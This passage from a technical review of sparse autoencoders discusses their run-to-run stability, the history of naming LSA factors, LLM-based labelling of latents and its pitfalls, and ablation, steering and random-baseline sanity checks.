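A dictionary of thousands of latents has too many possible groups to check them all. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the property only for groups formed by combining the latents active on two real inputs. They proved that if two SAEs meet this weaker condition, reconstruct the data almost perfectly and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes will nearly match.

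They then modified a TopK autoencoder in three steps. First they let it keep the k largest weights by absolute value, so that weights could be negative. Next they added a penalty that pushes directions used together towards right angles. Finally they replaced the single-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. In the table, "overlap" is the number of latents active in both of two runs divided by the number active in at least one. The Pythia SAEs had 4,096 latents, with 40 active.

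| SAE | Artificial data: average cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: average cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative weights | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the right-angle penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

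The full version was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data. The comparison with an ordinary TopK autoencoder favours it, though, because the true weights in those data could be negative, and an ordinary TopK autoencoder can't represent a negative weight with a single latent.

On Pythia, two runs of the ordinary TopK autoencoder typically shared only about 23 of their 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40, although their average cosine was 0.81. Allowing negative weights raised the number shared to about 31, but the other changes undid the gain. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest stability. On an image model, the version with the right-angle penalty had the highest overlap, 0.59 against 0.52 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training now fails to find the best solution, although the design could represent it. Their theory explains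 what could go wrong, but their SAE does not yet reliably fix it.

### Concepts that lie on curves

Some instability may arise because the concepts are not single directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts whose values vary continuously or in a cycle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a loop, and those for years, temperatures and colours form other smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model seems to use these shapes.

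An SAE can represent a loop, such as the one formed by the days of the week, in more than one way. It can use a few latents that span the space containing the loop, all active for every day. Or it can use latents that each respond to one stretch of the loop and together cover all of it. These stretches have no natural starting point, so one run might centre a latent on Monday and another might centre one halfway between Monday and Tuesday. If both sets of latents cover the loop equally well, neither is more correct, and the SAE's loss gives no reason to prefer one.

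The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama used many more latents for each concept than the concept's space had dimensions, and the latents' ranges overlapped and were partly redundant. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. The researchers suggest interpreting such latents in groups. When they grouped latents by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another, they recovered known concepts, including temperature and colour, without labels. They consider this a workaround, since latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

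Their experiments compare SAE designs and concepts rather than random seeds, so the link with instability is still an inference. It also only partly fits the GPT-2 results, because Gerasimov's unstable latents often responded to word fragments, and a fragment such as "Tro" doesn't look like a point on a smooth curve.

### What agreement can establish

If an SAE's latents are a complete list of the features a language model really uses, then other runs should produce the same list. Nelson and colleagues call this kind of reproducibility a "bare minimum". The argument is weaker for a single latent, because a run that lacks it may have missed a real feature. But a latent that appears in one run out of 96 needs some other evidence before anyone treats it as part of the model.

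Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that the latents are true features, because every run can make the same mistake. An SVD, for example, mixes sport and law in the same way every time. In SAEs, the sparsity penalty rewards absorption whatever the seed, so the latent for "starts with S" could miss the word "short" in every run.

Nelson's theorem could guarantee that two runs agree on the absorbed version of the features. One of its conditions is that, for any latent, two inputs sometimes share only that latent. A faithful SAE would break this condition, because any two inputs that activated "short" would also both activate "starts with S". An absorbing SAE could satisfy it, because it switches off "starts with S" when "short" is active.

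Runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google's researchers that this is true of every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection, so matches between those SAEs are weaker evidence than they appear.

Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability alongside reconstruction error, and describing latents as one valid approximate decomposition instead of as the true features. They also point out that if two SAE designs differ by less than two runs of the same design do, the difference may have nothing to do with the design.

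### Making runs agree

The simplest remedies are to train for longer, use fewer active latents or choose a smaller dictionary. Researchers have also tried other training methods, each of which relies on an assumption about where the real features are.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, assume that feature directions lie close to the data. Their SAE builds each direction as a weighted average of 32,000 typical activations plus a small correction, whereas an ordinary SAE's directions can point anywhere. On DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the average cosine between runs rose from 0.54 with TopK to 0.93 with their method, and both explained about 89% of the variance. In a test with known answers, using images made by combining four objects, their best latent for each object detected it with about 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

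The improvement in stability is probably smaller than it looks. Nelson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.84 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, using 4,096 latents with 40 active, whereas Fel's comparison used 2,000 latents with about 200 active. Fel's published outline of the code also starts each direction at one of the typical activations. If the runs share those activations, they start from the same dictionary, which would make them more likely to agree. The method may not transfer to language, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions with it on text.

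Another approach assumes that surplus latents cause much of the disagreement between runs. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test across three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But roughly 90% of the latents collapsed to zero. At k = 40, only about 1,700 of 16,384 stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would give much the same result, but they did not test this.

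Their starting figure is also surprisingly low. Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of latents matched even when they compared only decoder directions, whereas Lim and colleagues found 64% on the same language model at k = 64. Training length may explain some of the gap. Among latents in Lim's runs that recurred in either all or none of the other runs, the share that recurred in all of them was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

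Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs without changing the training method. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same brief training.

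Pooling requires several training runs, and it assumes that the latents worth keeping are the ones that recur, which could exclude rare features that only some runs find. Stability also declined slightly during the final training, as some selected latents drifted towards directions that rarely recur, apparently because those directions improved the reconstruction.

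## Naming factors, by hand and by machine

A factorisation produces columns of numbers without names. Deerwester and colleagues didn't need to name them, since they only ranked documents. Other researchers, who wanted to describe what a collection contained, had been naming factors since the early 1960s. SAE researchers now leave most of the naming to language models, which can write and test labels for thousands of latents.

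### Labelling by hand

The manual procedure has hardly changed in sixty years. The analyst sorts the words by their weight on a factor (called a loading in factor analysis) and reads the top ten or thirty. Then the analyst does the same with the documents and thinks of a phrase that covers both lists.

In 1963 Borko and Bernick used factors to build a classification system for abstracts about computers. They started from 90 chosen words in 260 abstracts, factored the correlations between the words, and rotated several sets of factors. They settled on 21 factors they could interpret and made each one a category.

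People and a program then separately sorted the abstracts into these categories. For each category, the program multiplied the number of times each word occurred by the word's loading on that category, added up the results, and chose the category with the highest total. Suppose "circuit" occurs twice in an abstract and has a loading of 0.6 on one category, while "language" occurs once and has a loading of 0.7 on another. The program chooses the first category because its total is 1.2 and the second's is 0.7.

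The program's category matched the people's for 63% of the abstracts used in the factor analysis. For 90 new abstracts that each contained at least two of the chosen words, it matched on 44, or 49%. Random guessing among 21 equally common categories would be right about 5% of the time.

Borko and Bernick's test of automatic classification was also an early test of factor names. The people presumably relied on the category names, while the program used the loadings, so the two could agree only if the names conveyed the loadings fairly well. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because a bad name, a crude formula or a careless reader could cause it.

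In *Measuring the reliability of subject classification by men and machines*, Borko (1964) had three specialists sort 997 psychology abstracts into eleven categories, and compared them with one another as well as with the program. A program can't agree with all the specialists if they disagree among themselves. In his first study of this kind, he had warned that the choice of names was partly subjective and suggested treating each name as a hypothesis about what the factor meant.

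Management researchers later did the same with LSA. In *Uncovering the Intellectual Core of the Information Systems Discipline*, Sidorova, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2008) analysed 1,615 abstracts from three journals about how organisations use computers. They reduced 9,706 words to 1,318 stems ("collaborate" and "collaboration" both count as "collabor"), ran an SVD on the weighted counts, and rotated the word loadings with varimax. They examined solutions with 2 to 13 factors and one with 100. In each solution, they read only the loadings above a threshold that gave each word one factor on average, which left about 13 words per factor in the 100-factor solution.

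Their five-factor solution shows what the analyst has to work with:

| Label | Five highest-loading word stems |
|---|---|
| IT and organizations | plan, strateg, busi, firm, organiz |
| IS development | dss, decision, design, system, problem |
| IT and individuals | instrum, valid, measur, construct, perceiv |
| IT and markets | price, market, consum, product, seller |
| IT and groups | gss, team, meet, task, commun |

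("IS" is information systems, "dss" is decision support systems and "gss" is group support systems.) The label for markets is easy to accept, but the one for individuals is harder to accept because its top words are mostly about designing and checking questionnaires. Many studies of individual computer users rely on questionnaires, so the factor may reflect a research method as much as a subject. "IT and individuals" may have seemed right partly because it makes a neat set with organizations, groups and markets.

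In 2012 Evangelopoulos and two colleagues published *Latent Semantic Analysis*, which gives general advice on such studies and distinguishes interpreting the factors from using them to sort or predict. Bad labels do no harm to sorting or prediction, but they matter in interpretation because the labels are the result.

### How labels go wrong

A label based on a factor's top words can miss most of the factor. Suppose ten words have loadings of 0.3 and a thousand others have loadings of 0.04. The ten contribute 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 to the sum of squared loadings, and the thousand contribute 1,000 × 0.0016 = 1.6. An analyst who reads only the ten has seen 36% of the factor by this measure, and nothing in the list suggests there is more. The list also can't show which words are missing. For example, the SAE latent for words starting with S had a convincing list of top words, but "short" was not among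 them.

A factor's name can also be vague enough to cover two subjects. In the early 1960s Stiles, who worked with an indexed collection of about 100,000 documents, factored the index terms that tended to occur with "exposure". One factor was about corrosion and another about photography, but the third combined exposure to weather with exposure to radiation. Naming the third factor "environmental exposure" would make the two sound like one topic.

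Even the people who know a factor best may give it two different names. Sidorova and colleagues call one factor in their 13-factor solution "research methodology" in one table and "measurement instruments" in others. The narrower name fits better because the factor's top words are about questionnaires. Someone who saw only the broader name would expect the factor to include interviews and case studies.

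Negative loadings cause a different problem. Sidorova and colleagues selected loadings by absolute value, so a word could get onto a factor's list with a large negative loading. In a small example with six titles, one factor has loadings of −1.04 for "selection", −0.79 for "media" and −0.51 for "model", and they call it "media selection". This is reasonable, because reversing every sign on a factor leaves the fit unchanged. But "price and trust" would be a misleading label for a factor with loadings of 0.8 for "price" and −0.7 for "trust", even though both words would be near the top of its list. A document that uses each word once gets only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 from them, so the documents that fit the label best have almost no weight on the factor. An accurate label would be something like "price as opposed to trust", and it is often unclear what such an opposition means. SAEs mostly avoid this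 problem because a latent's value is zero or positive.

Interpretability can be worthless as evidence that factors are meaningful if researchers chose the factors for being interpretable. Borko and Bernick's 21 factors were all interpretable because the two researchers had looked for an interpretable set. Suppose people can think of a plausible name for 30% of arbitrary word lists. An analyst who extracts 100 meaningless factors and drops the ones without a name would end up with about 30 factors, all "interpretable". Better evidence for the 21 categories is that Borko and Bernick got very similar ones when they repeated the work with 90 words chosen by frequency, about half of them new.

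Sidorova and colleagues named all 100 factors in their largest solution, not just the easy ones. But someone who can name every factor may be finding names too easily. They named the hundredth factor "Internet and social integration of IT", although no paper loaded on it above the threshold. About 26% of the papers didn't load above the threshold on any of the 100 factors.

The most serious mistake is to treat a named factor as a thing that exists apart from the analysis. Sidorova and colleagues counted the papers on each factor in four successive five-year periods, which seems a natural way to follow the history of a field:

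| Factor | 1987–91 | 1992–96 | 1997–2001 | 2002–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT and organizations (5 factors) | 100 | 127 | 121 | 107 |
| IT management (13 factors) | 81 | 55 | 28 | 6 |
| Value of IT (13 factors) | 18 | 36 | 58 | 72 |

Research on organizations was steady in the five-factor solution, but in the 13-factor solution one branch of it almost vanished and another quadrupled. Sidorova and colleagues point out that these two changes offset each other, and they sensibly treat the solutions as views of the field at different levels of detail. A reader who saw only the five-factor labels would conclude that little had changed.

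### Asking people to find the intruder

Topic models replaced LSA as the usual way to summarise a collection of documents using named themes. Researchers judged them mainly by how well they predicted the words of new documents. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues asked whether the models that predicted best also had the topics that made the most sense to people.

Their main test needs no labels. People see a topic's five most probable words and one intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and try to pick out the intruder. Almost everyone would pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but people can only guess if the topic has no clear theme. Girrbach and Akata later gave a version of this test to a language model. A second test checks whether the model assigns topics to the right documents. People see a document's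 title and a short extract, along with three topics that the model gives high weight in that document and one that it doesn't, and again look for the intruder.

The researchers fitted PLSA, LDA and the correlated topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and from Wikipedia. The correlated topic model extends LDA by allowing some topics to occur together more often than others. The researchers fitted each type of model to each collection with 50, 100 and 150 topics, for 18 models in all. Eight paid online workers did each task.

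The correlated topic model was often the best at predicting new text, yet its topics generally did worst in the word test. A better statistical fit did not make the topics easier to understand, and sometimes came with topics that were harder to understand. Reconstruction error also measures fit, so choosing an SAE by it may not produce features that are easier to interpret.

Word intrusion guards against an analyst's skill at finding names for topics, because the person taking the test can fail to spot the intruder. It still depends on a topic's top five words, so a topic could pass easily even if its other words don't fit together.

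### Replacing the people with a formula

Paying people to look for intruders is slow, so most researchers turned to automatic coherence scores. These measure how often a topic's top words occur together in some large collection of text. A common version uses normalised pointwise mutual information. For two words u and v, it is

$$\text{NPMI}(u,v)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}}{-\log P(u,v)}$$

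where P(u) is the share of passages that contain u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both words. It is 0 if the words are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. If each word is in 1% of passages and both are in 0.5%, the words occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, and the score is log 50 / log 200, or 0.74. The coherence of a topic is the average over all pairs of its top words.

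*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) checked such automatic scores against human judgments. Researchers had developed the scores for older topic models, then used them to argue that newer neural models were better, without new human tests. The study compared one classical model with two neural ones on two standard collections, asking people to rate topics and spot intruder words. The automatic scores showed a best model in cases where the human results did not.

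So a formula whose scores match people's judgments of one family of models may not match their judgments of the next. The risk is greater once developers use the formula to choose models, since some models will score high for reasons unrelated to readers' judgments. The same could happen with any automatic score for SAE labels.

### Labels written by language models

Labeling a dictionary of 16,000 latents by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 1,300 hours. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published a method for labeling single neurons with a language model, and SAE researchers soon adopted it for latents.

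The researcher runs the language model under study over a large body of text and records where each latent is active. A second language model, the explainer, reads a selection of passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a short description. A language model acting as a judge then uses the description to predict what the latent does on other passages. The label is scored on how accurate these predictions are, whereas hand-written labels for LSA factors were usually not scored.

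*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score a latent's label. In simulation, the original method, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This takes a lot of computation. In detection, the judge sees several passages and picks out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. A label that describes the passage only in general terms can score well in detection, but fuzzing also requires the label to identify the right words.

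### Scoring one label

Suppose a latent responds to rivers and the explainer has labeled it "bodies of water". The judge reads 100 passages in which the latent is active and 100 random ones in which it is not, none of which the explainer was given.

| | Latent active | Latent inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts active | 90 | 5 |
| Judge predicts inactive | 10 | 95 |

The judge's precision is 90/95, or 95%, and its recall is 90/100, or 90%. F1 combines the two:

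$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.947\times 0.90}{0.947+0.90}=0.92$$

This is a high score for a label that isn't quite right. Two worse labels would have very different scores. With "the river Danube", the judge might find only 30 of the active passages and make no false predictions, for an F1 of 0.46. With "geography", it might find all 100 and wrongly add 40 others, for an F1 of 0.83. A balanced test penalizes labels that are too narrow much more than labels that are too broad.

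The leniency comes from the high proportion of active passages in the test. In ordinary text, the latent may be active in only one passage in a thousand, or 100 out of 100,000. A judge with the label "bodies of water" finds 90 of those 100 but also wrongly picks 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 passages. Precision falls from 95% to under 2%. This hardly matters to someone browsing a dictionary out of curiosity, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use the latent as an alarm for a rare topic, because the label is a poor guide to when the alarm will go off.

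The choice of inactive passages also affects the result. Most random passages have nothing to do with water, so they can't show that the label should have been "rivers". Inactive passages about lakes and seas would, because the judge would pick nearly all of them.

The active passages can also mislead if they all come from the top of the list. Suppose the latent is active in 1,000 passages, the strongest 100 are about rivers, and most of the other 900 are about traffic or money "flowing". With the label "rivers", the judge might find 90 of the strongest 100 and 180 of the other 900. Recall is then 90% on the strongest passages but 27% on all 1,000. A scoring test that samples only the strongest passages repeats the old mistake of reading only the top of a factor.

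Heap and colleagues report a different summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge is more confident about a randomly chosen active example than about a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common active passages are, which makes it convenient for comparing latents, but it also means that AUROC doesn't show the fall in precision when they are rare.

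### High scores from networks that have learned nothing

If good labels show that an SAE has found what a language model learned, then an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should get bad ones. Heap and colleagues tested this on the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on several versions of each model:

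- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread, with or without the original token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input)
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a token occurred, so that the same word never looked the same twice

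For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had Meta's Llama 3.1 70B write and test the labels. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. On several measures of reconstruction, the trained and randomised versions were also much closer to each other than to the control. Results were similar when they repeated some cases with SAEs trained on ten times as much text, and when they changed the dictionary size and sparsity on one of the smaller models.

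A random network can have readable latents because it applies the same random operations to every input. The word "river" therefore produces similar activations wherever it occurs, and an SAE can learn a latent that responds to them. The label "the word *river*" is then accurate and easy for the judge to use. The control breaks the link between a word and its vector, so its latents have no such simple pattern to respond to.

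Heap and colleagues checked whether the latents were this simple by measuring how widely each one spread its activation over different tokens. They used entropy, −Σp log₂p, where p is each token's share of the latent's total activation. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The label scores did not reflect this difference between the latents of trained and randomised models.

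A linear layer, even a random one, preserves any sparse structure in its input, because if x is a sum of directions D weighted by a sparse code z, then Wx is a sum of the directions WD weighted by the same code. In small simulations with nonlinear layers, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network can also make its input look sparser. They leave open which of the two effects matters more in the language models.

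*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* concludes that a high average label score is not evidence that SAEs have found learned features in a trained model. It does not claim that they fail to find them. The paper's later title makes it clearer that the problem is with the metrics.

### How far the result reaches

Bricken and colleagues, however, had found that label scores did separate trained from random models when the models had only one layer. Heap and colleagues partly agree, since randomised versions of their smallest models scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew. They also cite work on chess models, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in the trained model than in a random one. They suggest that words are already sparse and meaningful before any processing, while an important idea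 in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything sparse in the input. On this view, the scores for language were high because so many latents could score well by responding to a single word.

The scores still seem valid as a measure of whether a label fits its latent. If a latent in a random network responds to "river" and the label is "the word *river*", the label is correct and deserves its high score. The mistake, it seems, was to treat the score as a measure of what the network had learned. If so, average label scores can't support the argument researchers had been using them to make, that their SAEs revealed the workings of language models.

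How often latents recur from run to run does separate trained models from randomised ones. In the experiments on GPT-2, SAEs trained on a randomised copy had few recurring latents, although many of their latents had plausible labels. In trained models, Gerasimov and colleagues found higher detection scores for latents that recurred than for ones that didn't.

The study covers only one family of language models and one source of text, and one language model both wrote and judged the labels. A hundred latents is also a small sample of the largest SAEs, which had about 262,000. That is enough to estimate an average, but it would miss a small group of abstract latents that only the trained model had. Researchers might be looking for just such a group, so it would be better to compare distributions of scores, or to compare only the latents that respond to many different tokens.

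### Better tests of labels

The most important change since 2025 has been the use of random baselines. A label score of 0.85, for example, is less impressive if the baseline scores 0.83. Heap and colleagues recommend running every label test on a randomised model as well as the trained one, and also measuring how abstract the latents are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with random baselines that replace part of the SAE instead of the language model.

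In a test of a latent's label, the explainer and the judge should see different passages. The active passages should include weak activations as well as strong ones, and the inactive passages should include near misses, such as passages about lakes for a latent labelled "rivers". It helps to report precision and recall separately and to estimate precision at the latent's real frequency. Language models often write labels such as "coherent English text", which fit almost any passage. A simple way to catch these is to subtract the share of inactive passages that fit the label from the share of active ones that do. If 98% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones fit, the label barely distinguishes the two.

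Researchers should also score a random sample of latents, including those for which the explainer found no good label. Otherwise they repeat the selection problem of the 21 factors on a larger scale. People should also check some of the judge's decisions because, as Hoyle's group argued about coherence, a score that nobody has compared with human judgments on the current kind of model may no longer measure what it once did.

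These habits are not universal. He et al. put "interpretable features" in the title of their 2026 paper, but they highlight evaluations of reconstruction, how well the language model's performance is preserved, and steering towards refusals. All three evaluations are useful, and none requires any latent to have a correct label.

### Accurate labels for the wrong axes

Machine labelling improves on the way people named LSA factors because the explainer has to write a description that can be tested on passages it has not seen. If the test covers a wide enough sample of passages, it can expose labels that fit only those that activate the latent most strongly. It can also give an unbiased estimate of how many latents have good labels, provided the latents are sampled at random.

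Measuring a label's precision and recall can't show that the latent is the right unit. In the collection of sport and law documents, the first SVD factor has a nonzero weight for all 90 documents about sport, law or both, and for no others. A careful judge using the label "about sport or law" would pick out exactly those 90 documents, so the label's precision and recall are both 100%. After rotation, one factor has a nonzero weight for only the 50 documents about sport, and the label "about sport" also gets 100% on both measures.

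Both labels are true, so the test gives no reason to prefer one factor to the other. Simulation scoring wouldn't help. The weights on the first SVD factor are 0.71 for documents about one of the subjects and 1.41 for documents about both, so a judge could predict them perfectly by counting the subjects in each document.

A better label would not fix absorption either. A more careful explainer might well label the latent that Chanin and colleagues found "words that start with S, except *short*". That label would be accurate, but the dictionary would still split one property of the language model between two latents.

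Whether a label is short depends on which words people happen to have, so the factor with the simpler label isn't necessarily the better one. Preferring "sport" to "sport or law" because it is shorter would be a good rule if language models divided up the world the way English vocabulary does. But although "sibling" is shorter than "brother or sister", a language model could represent either one combined property or two separate ones. Comparing the labels' lengths, or how well each label predicts where a latent is active, can't show which.

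## What factors are good for, and whether the model uses them

Researchers can test whether a latent's direction matters to a language model by changing the latent and running the model again. They can't test LSI's factors this way, because they can't have the documents written again without one of the factors. To find out whether the latent is useful, they can compare the SAE with a simpler method on the same task, as LSI's inventors compared LSI with word matching.

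### Removing a latent

Ablation means removing a latent's contribution from an activation. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, do it in four steps:

1. Run the language model on a prompt as far as the SAE's layer, and encode the activation x as z.
2. Decode z to get the reconstruction x̂.
3. Set the latent's value zⱼ to zero and decode again.
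4. Put each of the two reconstructions in place of x, run the remaining layers, and subtract one output from the other.

If dⱼ is the latent's direction and φ stands for everything the model does after that layer, the effect of the ablation is

$$\Delta_j=\varphi(\hat{x}-z_j d_j)-\varphi(\hat{x})$$

The outputs here are logits, the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities.

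Comparing the ablated reconstruction with x̂ instead of x keeps the SAE's reconstruction error out of the measurement. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 with the original activation, 8 with the reconstruction, and 7 with the reconstruction minus the latent's contribution. Removing the latent lowers the logit by 1, but comparing with the original activation would give a drop of 3. Another solution is to add the reconstruction error back after the ablation, which is the same as subtracting zⱼdⱼ from x.

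An ablation also needs a control, because removing almost anything from an activation may do some damage. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the prompt labels several groups of words, and Gemma-2-2B has to supply the right label when one group appears in a new list. Nine latents of a TopK autoencoder were active on at least 90% of these prompts. Ablating all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts the model had answered correctly. Ablating nine other latents of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6%, averaged over 20 random choices. Other effects were much smaller. Removing five latents of a ReLU autoencoder reduced accuracy on a copying task by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the controls.

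The first result is good evidence that the later layers depend on something the nine latents carry, at least on these prompts, but it doesn't show that each of the nine matters. An ablation with no effect is harder to interpret, because the same information may also be in another latent or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Turning a latent up

To steer a model, a researcher picks a latent j, chooses a strength α, and replaces the activation x with x + αdⱼ while the model generates text. In 2024 Anthropic did this with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and got a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in almost all its answers. The strength usually needs tuning. If α is too small, nothing changes. If it is too large, the later layers receive an activation unlike any in training, and the text may stop making sense.

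Ablation tests whether a direction matters where the latent is already active. Steering can also produce effects where the latent would normally be off, so a successful steering experiment is weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works.

A dependable control should push the output the same way in different contexts. The immediate change to the activation always lies along dⱼ, but later layers can turn it into quite different changes in the logits. Hoang and colleagues ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the directions of the resulting changes. Very few latents had one consistent direction. Among TopK latents that helped to edit which country a city is in, 14 of the 1,167 with enough data had one. Among latents for copying or following patterns in the prompt, 3 of 239 cases had one, across three kinds of SAE.

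A copying latent can hardly have a fixed effect on the output, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require different next words. A single direction can also be a poor way to control concepts that lie on curves, such as the days of the week. The counts depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and many latents fitted none of their categories. Still, a latent can clearly have an accurate label and a large effect without being a reliable way to steer the model.

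### Why an effect does not identify the model's own units

Suppose the later layers measure how much an activation is about sport by taking its dot product with a direction s of length 1. Adding αd to the activation changes that measurement by α(s · d). The change is zero only if d is perpendicular to s, so almost any direction will noticeably change the measurement if α is large enough.

Now suppose the model represents sport and law separately, along perpendicular directions s and l, but the SAE has a single latent for both, with direction (s + l)/√2. Steering with a strength of √2 adds s + l. The model writes more about sport, and someone who tested only for sport would count that as a success. Testing for law as well would show that the latent mixes the two.

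Even that test would miss some errors. Let n be a direction at right angles to s that the later layers ignore. A latent with direction 0.8s + 0.6n has exactly the same effects as s if we make its strength 1.25 times as large. No experiment on the output could distinguish the two, although the model uses only s.

An effect therefore shows that a latent overlaps with something the model uses. To argue that the latent is the model's own unit, a researcher would at least have to show that other ways of dividing up the same activations work less well.

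### Dictionaries that are partly random

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, compares ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, to restricted versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. One version had fixed random decoder directions, so only the encoder could learn. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust the thresholds and the decoder but not the directions that determine when a latent is active. In a softer version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

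They tested all the versions in several ways. For probing, they used a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment or language, from one or five latents. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, they replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the language model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as that people in Paris speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

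| BatchTopK autoencoder, L0 of 160 | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Labels for the softer version also scored nearly as well as those for the trained SAE (0.88 against 0.90). The paper's abstract compares the trained SAE with the best restricted version on each test, which makes the random dictionaries look closer to the trained SAE overall than any one of them was.

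The probing result is the most damaging for SAEs. The best trained latent beats guessing by 22 percentage points, but a random encoder, whose latents have no learned activation patterns, beats it by 14. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by luck. Finding one latent that detects sentiment fairly well is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found the model's representation of sentiment.

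The editing result is less damaging than it looks. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail completely at the target and preserve everything else, so the random decoder's 0.55 is close to useless, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a real success. At a later layer of the same model, all these versions, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could not separate good dictionaries from bad ones there.

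Only the softer version matched the trained SAE at editing, and it is much less random than "near its random start" suggests. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a real feature at right angles to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f obeys the restriction and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction, but latents can still learn to move much closer to features without matching them. With a stricter limit of 0.95, a latent can still have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

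The labelling score has a similar weakness, because the encoder in the softer version could learn when each latent should be active. With the random encoder, only about 30% of latents had labels scoring above 0.7. Like the earlier results on randomised language models, this suggests that a high average label score should be compared with a baseline, but it doesn't show that trained and random latents are equally readable.

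Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations, built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. Each SAE had the right number of latents and the right L0. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

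These artificial data may be harder than real activations, because the number of features present was a fifth of the number of dimensions. The SAEs on Gemma used 160 latents for 2,304 dimensions, or 7%. But real features have correlations that the artificial ones lacked, which could make them harder to recover. TopK's near-perfect score did not carry over to Gemma, where its restricted versions came about as close to the trained version as those of the other designs did. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs can't work.

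### Working with known concepts

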